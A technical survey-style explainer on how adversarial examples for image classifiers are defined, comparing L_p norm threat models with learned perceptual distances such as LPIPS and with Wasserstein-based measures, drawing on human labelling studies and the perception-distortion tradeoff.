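# Learned perceptual distances and Wasserstein critics as alternatives to L_p norms for defining adversarial examples

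## Adversarial examples and where pixel norms fail

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The usual case is a photograph with faint noise added. For example, people still see a panda, but an image classifier that recognised the panda in the original now labels it a worm. Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their respective colleagues described the effect in concurrent work in 2013, and nobody has yet found a full defence.

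The definition of an adversarial example depends on what a person would see, which a computer cannot check, so researchers instead require the altered image to be close to the original under some distance. This distance is nearly always an $L_p$ norm, which compares the two images pixel by pixel. It often doesn't match human perception, so researchers have proposed replacements. Learned perceptual distances compare the internal features that a trained network produces for the two images. Wasserstein distances measure how much brightness must move, and how far, to turn one image into the other or, when a trained "critic" estimates them, compare whole collections of images. Any replacement has to compete with the norms on what they do well, which is easiest to see from how an attack works.

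### How an attack works

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a colour image of the same size has 3,072. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ turns the list $x$ into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is small when the network gives the true label $y$ a high probability. The training procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

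Without a limit the attacker could swap the panda for a picture of a bus, which would prove nothing. The limit is the threat model, the stated set of changes an attacker may make. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the whole definition as three conditions on a classifier $F$, an original $x$ of class $c$, an altered image $\hat{x}$, a distance $D$ and a budget $\varepsilon$:

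$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c, \qquad D(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon .$$

The classifier gets the original right and the altered image wrong, and the two lie within the budget of each other. For $D$ most work takes

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\hat{x}_i - x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance. As $p$ approaches infinity, the largest difference dominates, so $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. $L_0$, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many pixels changed. The $L_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ is the set of all images within $L_p$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. A common budget for small colour photographs is $8/255$ in $L_\infty$. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight levels.

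The attacker now wants the point in the ball where the loss is highest. If the loss were a straight slope, one step would do: move every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Real losses bend, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

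$\Pi$ denotes projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with a budget of $8/255$ and steps of $2/255$, four upward steps use up the budget, and the projection undoes the fifth. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

The same procedure yields a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, posed training as a contest between two optimisers,

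$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ holds the permitted changes. In practice one runs PGD on each training image and then updates the parameters on the attacked version, which is what adversarial training means. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack with the $8/255$ budget.

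That second figure measures robust accuracy, the share of test images for which no successful change exists anywhere in the ball. Nobody can search the whole ball, so a measured value is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out. To keep the bound reasonably tight, researchers mostly report results against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and compare those results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

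### Why norms became the default

Much of the appeal of $L_p$ norms is that they require little computation. Computing an $L_p$ distance takes one pass over the pixels, and projection is also simple. For $L_\infty$, one clips each pixel to its permitted range, and for $L_2$, one scales an oversized perturbation down to the maximum allowed length. Projection needs to be fast because adversarial training does it several times for every image in every pass over the data. Computing a Wasserstein distance between two images is much slower. It requires solving an optimisation problem whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of pixels, as *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) explains.

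A fixed norm and radius also let people compare papers. The 45.8% reported in 2017 and the figures near 74% reported seven years later refer to the same ball on the same test set, although the later attacks are stronger. A ball with a simple shape also makes it far easier to certify a model, meaning to prove that no change within the budget alters its output, because the proof must bound what the network can do over the entire ball. Wong and colleagues noticed that some certification methods do not depend much on the shape but had been trained and evaluated only on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ balls, which they attributed largely to a lack of alternatives.

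Researchers adopted pixel norms mainly for convenience, and they were open about it. Mądry and colleagues called the $L_\infty$ ball a natural notion and, in the same paragraph, named better notions of perceptual similarity as an important direction for research. Nearly nine years later, *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes pixel norms as still widely used and their relation to human perception as "not straightforward".

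### Large in the norm, slight to the eye

In a 32 by 32 greyscale image whose columns alternate between black (0) and white (1), a one-pixel shift to the right, with the pattern continuing at the edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. All 1,024 values change by 1, so the $L_2$ distance is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ and the $L_\infty$ distance is 1. If the stripes stay in place and every pixel changes by $8/255$ instead, the $L_2$ distance is $32 \times 8/255$, about 1.0, and the $L_\infty$ distance is about 0.03. A viewer would call both results the same striped pattern, but under either norm the shift is about 32 times as large as the second change.

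The shifted stripes are as far from the original as any image of that size can be, so any ball around the original that includes them also includes every possible image. A blank grey square is only half as far away (16 in $L_2$, 0.5 in $L_\infty$). This happens because an $L_p$ norm ignores where pixels are, so scrambling the pixels of both images in the same way doesn't change the distance between them.

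Stripes are the worst case, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but slightly rotating and translating a photograph can still produce a large $L_p$ distance. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-sized pictures that another group had slightly rotated and translated until a network mistook a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. Both changes measured at least 15.83 in $L_2$ (maximum 55.43) and at least 0.87 in $L_\infty$ (maximum 1).

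Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small norm is not *necessary* for similarity, because images can look alike without being close. An attacker who searches only the norm ball will miss such images, and a defender who trains only on the ball will be unprepared for them. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested adversarially trained networks on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five kinds of attack: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to the JPEG compression. Accuracy was 0.5% for the network trained against $L_\infty$ attacks and 12.3% for the one trained against $L_2$ attacks.

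A change can also be plainly visible without changing the correct label. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that people still named the object in a photograph correctly more than 93% of the time when it was overlaid with geometric masks at up to about half opacity, a very large change in pixel terms.

### Small in the norm, wrong to the eye

Sharif and colleagues also claim that a small norm is not *sufficient* for similarity, and they ran an experiment to test this. Asking people how similar two images are gives answers that are hard to interpret, so they asked for labels instead. If one group's label for the original image disagrees with another group's label for the altered version, the two images certainly differ perceptually. They recruited 399 people online across three studies, one per norm. Each participant labelled 25 images, which were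 either all unaltered, all altered to fool a network, or all altered by a comparable amount to fool people as well.

The $L_0$ study used handwritten digits from MNIST. For the last group, a member of the team redrew 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. The other two studies used CIFAR-10 and an automatic attack. The researchers steered the attack towards or away from the original image with SSIM, an older measure of image quality that compares local structure.

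| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $L_2$, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $L_\infty$, distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages give how often participants chose the correct label, and the two right-hand columns are the ones to compare. In the $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ rows, the altered images have the same perturbation budget, but people read one set far better than the other, so the norm cannot explain the difference. The redrawn digits are a more extreme case, because participants were confident in their wrong answers, at 4.19 on a scale of five.

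How far this applies depends on the budgets, two of which were generous. An $L_\infty$ distance of 0.1 is about $25/255$, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by $8/255$ produces an $L_2$ distance of only 1.7. Sharif and colleagues conceded that at lower thresholds it might be impossible to fool people. $L_\infty$ also avoids one failure of $L_2$. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in $L_2$, whereas noise of 0.3 on every pixel, a standard MNIST budget, produces an $L_2$ distance of 8.4. $L_2$ thus places a different digit closer than a noisy copy of the same one. In $L_\infty$, the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart, well outside the 0.3 budget.

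Even at lower thresholds, an attack can change what an image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 73.71% robust accuracy at the ordinary $8/255$, a record at the time. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked test images it got wrong. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid because the attack had removed the object or replaced it with another. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

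If we assume that people would have labelled all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the benchmark is 90.46%. A perfect score would then require a classifier to disagree with human observers. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately extrapolated from their training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% no matter how much computing power was used, and they read the match as support for both estimates. The match is suggestive, but both estimates are rough. The three raters belonged to the research team, and they also mislabelled some of the unaltered photographs, which are tiny and blurred. But each rater's accuracy fell by at least 21% between the clean and the attacked versions, so blur cannot account for the whole effect.

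The norm ball has not changed since 2017, but networks have become more robust, which plausibly explains why it took so long to notice that perturbations inside the ball can change what people see. An attack can fool a weak network without altering anything a person relies on, and only a strong network forces the attack to make the image look like a different animal. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made against robust networks misled people more easily. If this explanation is right, the flaw in the norm gets worse as defences improve.

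Later evidence points the same way but is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience at the Swiss university EPFL agreed with the attacker's label for images attacked within $8/255$. The audience had only a short list of classes to choose from, which must have made agreement more likely.

A valid robustness certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found small changes to inputs that provably leave a certified classifier's answer the same but cause human labellers to change theirs. They also showed that defending a model against ordinary adversarial examples makes it worse on these inputs.

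Changes made under the same budget can also differ in how visible they are. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants flagged 84% of one attack's images and about 30% of another's, though both attacks used a budget of $16/255$.

### Dropping the distance altogether

One response is to drop the distance constraint. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in distinguishing birds from bicycles, in which the attacker may submit any image. A defender publishes a model that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The model must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images, which prevents it from winning by always abstaining. The attacker has full access to the model and wins with a single image that every human judge considers an unambiguous bird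 but the model confidently classifies as a bicycle, or the reverse. A defence that remains unbroken for 90 days wins the main prize.

An unrestricted adversarial example in this sense does not have to be a modified version of an existing image. It may be a rotated photograph, a drawing, or a picture found by trying many candidates. The definition avoids the error that pixel norms make because it relies only on human judgment of the label.

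The drawback is that this definition depends on human judges. One cannot compute a gradient of their judgments or project an image onto the set they would accept, and adversarial training would have to consult them millions of times. Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day for this reason. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people rate unrestricted examples, found no automatic measure comparing an altered image with its original that could reliably replace the raters.

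The perceptual threat model of Laidlaw and colleagues lies in between. It admits every change that people cannot perceive, so it includes the shifted stripes but excludes a bright sticker on a stop sign, which an unrestricted attacker could use. Formally, it is again a ball, with the true perceptual distance $d^*$ in place of the norm. Because $d^*$ is hard to compute or optimise against, an approximation has to replace it in practice, and an attacker can exploit the approximation's errors.

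## Deciding what the measure must hold fixed

The perceptual threat model rules out the sticker on the stop sign and the unrestricted one allows it, because they hold different things fixed. Anyone replacing the pixel norm has to decide what to hold fixed before training or computing anything. The options are to require that the altered image look the same as its original, keep the same label, or look like a real image.

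An image can meet one requirement and fail another. The sticker keeps the label but changes the look. A photograph of another dog looks real, but nobody would mistake it for the original, and it may not keep the label if the classes are dog breeds.

What the measure should hold fixed depends on what the attacker needs. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade software that detects copies of the broadcast. The viewers want to see the match and will tolerate cropping or added borders, so the pirate only has to preserve the content. Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement needs audio that sounds innocent, and there may be no original recording to compare it with. Gilmer and colleagues complained that most defence papers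 assumed small changes to a given image without linking that assumption to a specific security concern.

A definition can also combine requirements. *SCOOTER* requires that people still give the altered image its original label, and that they rate it as hardly more modified than untouched images from the same source. The comparison uses the same source because old, low-resolution ImageNet photographs can look odd without any attack. In *SCOOTER*'s study of 346 people, six published attacks, which recolour images or rework them with an image generator, failed to produce images that passed as unmodified.

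### Closeness to the original and realism

A full-reference measure compares an altered image with its original. $L_p$ norms, SSIM and LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, the most widely used learned perceptual distance) are of this kind. A no-reference measure scores the altered image alone, as does a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. If a photograph of one dog is replaced with a photograph of another, a good full-reference measure gives a large distance between the two, but a good no-reference measure detects no flaw in the new photograph.

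Realism is hard to score, and choosing the images that a model assigns the highest probability does not work. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, shows why with a coin that lands heads slightly more than half the time. The most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Requiring the probability to be close to its usual value also fails, because with a perfectly fair coin every sequence has the same probability, so all heads would still pass.

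Comparing whole collections of images works better. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, define realism through a guessing game: an observer sees an image and says whether it is real or the output of an algorithm. If $p_X$ is the distribution of natural images and $p_{\hat X}$ that of the outputs, the best possible observer is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat X}).$$

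The total-variation distance $d_{TV}$ is 0 when the distributions are identical, in which case the observer can do no better than guess at random, and 1 when they do not overlap.

Blau and Michaeli then proved that realism and closeness to the original can conflict. In their setting an algorithm receives a degraded image $Y$, such as a blurred or noisy photograph, and outputs an estimate $\hat X$ of the original $X$. If its average distance from the original may be at most $D$, the smallest realism gap it can reach is

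$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X|Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)] \le D,$$

where $\Delta$ is any full-reference measure and $d$ is a distance between distributions. As $D$ falls, $P(D)$ can stay level or rise but never fall. For most choices of $d$ the curve is also convex, so the last small gains in closeness cost the most realism.

To see why, suppose a single pixel was black ($-1$) or white ($1$) with equal chance, and the damage erased it completely. Guessing grey ($0$) every time gives an average squared error of 1, the lowest possible, but no original pixel was grey. Guessing black or white at random matches the distribution of the originals exactly, but the average squared error is 2, because half the guesses are right and the other half are off by 2, a squared error of 4. For a whole photograph, the estimate with the lowest squared error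 is an average of all plausible originals, which is why it looks blurred. Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible average squared error.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error when the Wasserstein-2 distance (defined below) measures realism:

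$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2 .$$

$D^*$ is the lowest possible error, and $P^*$ is the realism gap of the estimate that achieves it. For the erased pixel, both are 1. Guessing $-0.5$ or $0.5$ at random halves the gap and raises the error to 1.25, which matches the formula. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) still uses this curve.

A better distance does not remove the conflict between closeness and realism. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, using six full-reference measures, one of which compared features inside a trained network. No algorithm was best at both under any measure, although the tradeoff tended to be milder for measures that capture what an image shows.

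Unlike a restoration algorithm, an attacker has the original image. Returning it unchanged gives zero distance and perfect realism, so the theorem sets no lower limit on what an attack can achieve. But for attacks too, neither a small distance nor a good realism score guarantees the other. Blau and Michaeli recommend evaluating restoration with both a distance measure and a realism measure, which seems sensible for any attack that goes beyond imperceptible noise.

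### Too sensitive or too invariant

If the label must stay fixed, a classifier can fail in two opposite ways. Tramèr and colleagues call whatever supplies the true label the "oracle", which in practice is a group of people. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when the oracle's does not, as in the usual adversarial example, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the oracle's changes.

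If the distance is poorly chosen, no radius rules out both errors. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple, a change of 19 in $L_2$. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that gives the same label to every image within 19 of the original must call the pineapple a goldfinch. One that does so only within a smaller radius may still misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

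They measured the problem on MNIST with what they call invariance attacks. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training digits of other classes for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of shape. Under $L_0$, it copied from the match into the test digit only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary, about 26 of 784 pixels on average in the successful cases. Under $L_\infty$, it blended the test digit towards its match as far as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled the digits, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new label.

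| Automatic attack | People chose a new label | Undefended network agreed with people | Binary-ABS agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 55% | 80% | 47% |
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| $L_\infty$, budget 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a defence for MNIST with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the 0.4 budget. The two right-hand columns count only images to which people gave a new label, so the $L_\infty$ figures are based on a few dozen images at most. Even so, every defended model that Tramèr and colleagues tested did worse than the undefended one on each attack. Altering digits by hand was also far more effective than using their program. When a member of the team did this within the 0.4 budget, people chose a new label for 88% of the digits.

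Another network was proven to return the original test label for at least 87% of test digits under any $L_\infty$ change up to 0.4. The proof was correct, and the network gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatically generated examples at that budget. But it agreed with people on only about 60% of those examples, and on 12% of the handmade ones. Ordinary testing would not reveal this disagreement, because MNIST contains only centred, straightened digits and may include nothing like the altered ones.

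A budget of 0.4 is very large, but the same problem occurs with photographs at smaller budgets. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied CIFAR-10 at $16/255$, twice the usual budget. At that size, some attacked images look unchanged, while others begin to resemble another class. One attacked frog looks partly like a deer, but adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "frog". Raising the budget for standard adversarial training from $8/255$ to $16/255$ reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%, which they attribute to this conflict between label and appearance.

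### Why a perfect distance is as hard as the task

A distance would avoid the dilemma if it always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle $\mathcal{O}$ if, for every image $x$ and all $x_1$ and $x_2$ with $\mathcal{O}(x_1) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(x_2) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2).$$

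Their lemma is that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle.

Someone with an aligned distance for handwritten digits could classify them perfectly by storing ten labelled images, one per digit, and giving each new image the label of the nearest stored one. Exactly one stored image shares the new image's true label, and alignment guarantees that it is closer than the other nine. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 when the classifier assigns two images the same label and 1 when it does not.

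This 0-or-1 distance ignores appearance, since it puts the photograph of another dog at distance 0 from the original. Any aligned distance must place a given 3 closer to every other 3, in any handwriting, than to a copy of itself with twenty pixels changed to make it a 5. Many people would probably say the given 3 looks more like the altered copy than like a 3 in different handwriting. A distance that reproduced human similarity judgements exactly could therefore meet the definition's requirement about looks but fail the definition because it violates the requirement about labels.

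The lemma concerns distances that are right about every image, so it does not rule out useful approximations. A distance that orders images correctly most of the time corresponds to a classifier that is right most of the time, and such classifiers already exist. A threat model also does not require full alignment, because its ball should exclude images that change the label but can also exclude many that keep it.

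Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose one such approximation, called projected displacement. They call a direction $u$ unsafe for an image $x$ if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The threat of a change $\delta$ is the distance it covers along an unsafe direction, divided by the distance $g(x,u)$ at which the label changes, for whichever direction gives the largest result:

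$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle,\, 0)}{g(x,u)} .$$

The exact version requires the true label of every possible image, as the lemma suggests. The practical version uses the directions from $x$ to 50 training images of each other class and assumes that the label changes halfway to each one. Muthukumar and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs with 150 combinations of damage type (such as blur, noise or compression) and severity. A single threshold admitted most of the damage and excluded changes that turned one photograph into another of a different class, which no $L_\infty$ threshold could do. The test was fairly easy, though, because every change that altered the label replaced the whole picture, whereas a real attacker might change only a few important pixels.

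### Three uses of "Wasserstein"

Papers on adversarial examples use the name Wasserstein for three different things, all built on one formula. For distributions $\mu$ and $\gamma$, Freirich and colleagues give it as

$$W_p^p(\mu, \gamma) = \inf_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}_{(U,V) \sim \nu}\big[\|U - V\|^p\big].$$

The plan $\nu$ pairs portions of $\mu$ with portions of $\gamma$, and the formula gives the lowest average cost of any such plan. Papers differ in what $U$ and $V$ stand for.

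The image Wasserstein distance treats the brightness of each image as a distribution over pixel positions, with both images scaled to the same total brightness. If one-pixel-wide vertical stripes shift by one column, each unit of brightness moves one pixel, so the distance is small even though every pixel value has changed. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter use this distance to limit their attacks.

In other uses, $U$ and $V$ are whole images and the distributions are two collections, such as real photographs and the output of a generator. Finding the optimal transport plan over all possible images is impractical, so researchers estimate the distance with a Wasserstein critic, a discriminator whose slope is limited. Blau and Michaeli did this to compare programs that remove noise from images of digits. The result describes the collections, not any particular pair of images. If a collection were shuffled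 so that every photograph took the place of a different one, the distance between the original and shuffled collections would be exactly zero.

In robust training, the Wasserstein distance limits how far the data distribution as a whole may shift. The model minimises its loss on the worst distribution $Q$ within distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, W_p(Q, P) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

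The budget applies to an average over images, so with $p = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the attacker may move every image by 0.1, or move one image in ten by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. Robust accuracy under this budget isn't comparable with robust accuracy under a ball around each image.

Both calculations over collections still need a distance $\|U - V\|$ between two individual images, and this distance is often a pixel norm. When it is, the shifted stripes are as far from the original as before.

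### A checklist for any candidate

Any replacement for the pixel norm should meet four conditions.

- It agrees with people on the chosen requirement. For looks, they can say which of two images is closer to a reference. For labels, they can name the object, and for realism they can guess whether anyone has altered the image. Success on one of these tasks says little about the others.
- It has usable gradients, and projection onto its budget is quick. The changes that projected displacement permits form a convex set, so an exact projection is possible. Muthukumar and colleagues note that this does not hold for DreamSim, a learned perceptual distance tuned on human judgements, where projection is only approximate and usually slow.
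- Its budget means roughly the same thing for every image. Pixel norms do badly here: Addepalli and colleagues found that whether an attack within a fixed $L_\infty$ budget can change the true label depends on the contrast of the image.
- It stays accurate when someone optimises against it. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS with its standard network could not separate attacks that kept the label from attacks that changed it, although LPIPS with an adversarially trained network could. Theis warns that flaws in a realism score often appear only once optimisation begins, so a candidate that agrees with people on ordinary distorted images may still fail on images an attacker has designed to exploit it.

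## Training a distance on human similarity judgements

Agreement with people is the only one of those four conditions that developers can train for directly. They collect many human judgements about which images look alike and adjust a distance until it reproduces them.

Older perceptual measures relied on design instead. The best known is SSIM, the structural similarity index, which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It slides a small window over both images and, at each position, compares the two patches $x$ and $y$ by their average brightness $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$:

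$$\mathrm{SSIM} = B \cdot S, \qquad B = \frac{c_1 + 2\mu_x\mu_y}{c_1 + \mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2}, \qquad S = \frac{c_2 + 2\sigma_{xy}}{c_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2} .$$

$B$ compares the brightness of the patches, and $S$ compares their contrast and pattern. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average over all windows. Because the variances are in the denominator of $S$, the same noise lowers the score less in grass than in a clear sky, where people would notice it more.

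SSIM still compares pixels at matching positions, so it fails on the shifted stripes. In a window with as many black columns as white ones, the shift leaves the mean and variance unchanged but makes the covariance the negative of the variance. The score is close to $-1$, the lowest possible. A blank grey square of the same average brightness scores about 0, so SSIM ranks it as the closer match, just as the $L_2$ norm does.

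### How LPIPS compares two images

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues replaced these hand-picked statistics with the internal activations of a convolutional network, such as AlexNet or VGG, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Their distance is called LPIPS. Each layer of the network applies a set of small filters to its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly the filter responds at each location. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to larger patterns.

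The computation has five steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).
2. At each location in each layer, treat the activations of all channels as one vector and divide it by its length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. Multiply each channel by a weight.
4. Subtract one image's vector from the other's, square the differences and add them up.
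5. Average the results over all locations in a layer, then sum over the layers.

As a formula,

$$d(x,x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}$ are the normalised vectors of the two images at location $(h,w)$ of layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of that layer's grid, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its weight in $w_l$.

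This formula gives a squared distance. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, take the square root because their robustness proofs need the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C). Squared distances can violate it. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. A budget of 0.5 on the square-rooted distance equals a budget of 0.25 on the squared distance, so comparing LPIPS budgets across papers requires checking which distance each paper uses.

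Adversarial work often leaves out the weights. Laidlaw and colleagues divide each layer's normalised activations $\hat{g}_l(x)$ by the square root of the number of locations and join all the layers into one long vector:

$$\phi(x) = \left( \frac{\hat{g}_1(x)}{\sqrt{H_1 W_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat{g}_L(x)}{\sqrt{H_L W_L}} \right), \qquad d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2 .$$

The result is the square root of LPIPS with every weight set to 1, which is the Euclidean distance between two feature vectors. It needs no human judgements, so one can compute it with any convolutional classifier, including the one under attack.

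Suppose a layer has a single location and two channels. Activations of $(3,4)$ have length 5 and normalize to $(0.6, 0.8)$, and activations of $(4,3)$ normalize to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The normalized activations differ by 0.2 in each channel, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04}$, about 0.28. Activations of $(6,8)$ also normalize to $(0.6, 0.8)$, so their distance from $(3,4)$ is 0, even though both filters respond twice as strongly.

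Normalisation keeps only the ratios between channels, so an attacker can multiply every channel at a location by the same factor without adding to the distance at that layer. The change may still add to the distance at another layer, but this isn't guaranteed, and two different images can have an LPIPS distance of 0. Voráček and Hein therefore call LPIPS a semi-metric, since a true metric is 0 only for identical inputs.

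Because the distance averages over locations, a small but important detail can also change without affecting the total much. If the difference between $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ occurs at one location in a 16 by 16 grid and everything else matches, the layer adds only $0.08/256$, about 0.0003, to the squared distance.

### Fitting the weights to people's choices

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgements in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). Most come from a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, in which a person sees a patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and says which version is closer to the original. People took about three seconds per answer. The patches are only 64 by 64 pixels, which encourages people to compare colour, texture and sharpness rather than what the picture shows.

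The training questions use images distorted by noise, blur, colour shifts, small warps, compression and combinations of these, as well as the flawed output of 96 small networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to repair damaged images. The test questions add the output of real programs that enlarge, deblur or colour images, or generate in-between video frames.

For each question, the fitting procedure computes the distances $d_0$ and $d_1$ from the original to the two distorted patches. A small auxiliary network $G$ turns them into a predicted probability that a person chooses the second patch. If a share $h$ of people did choose it, the loss is

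$$-h \log G(d_0,d_1) - (1-h)\log\big(1 - G(d_0,d_1)\big),$$

which is lowest when the prediction equals $h$. Training adjusts $G$ and the channel weights together and leaves the image network fixed. After each step it resets any negative weight to zero, because with a negative weight a larger difference in a channel would bring two images closer together. The finished distance uses the weights and discards $G$.

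AlexNet has 1,152 of these weights, and training set about half of them to zero, including 80% of those in the first layer. A difference that appears only in those channels therefore adds nothing to the weighted LPIPS distance. The unweighted version includes these channels, but Laidlaw and colleagues chose it to avoid collecting human judgements.

Scoring has to allow for the fact that people disagree. Five people answered each test question. If four of them preferred the first patch, a distance that also ranks it closer earns 0.8, and a distance that ranks it farther away earns 0.2. With $p$ for the share who preferred the first patch, the score is the average over all questions of

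$$p \cdot \mathbf{1}[d_0 < d_1] + (1-p)\cdot \mathbf{1}[d_0 > d_1] + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\mathbf{1}[d_0 = d_1],$$

a rule that *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) still applies. Random guessing scores 50%.

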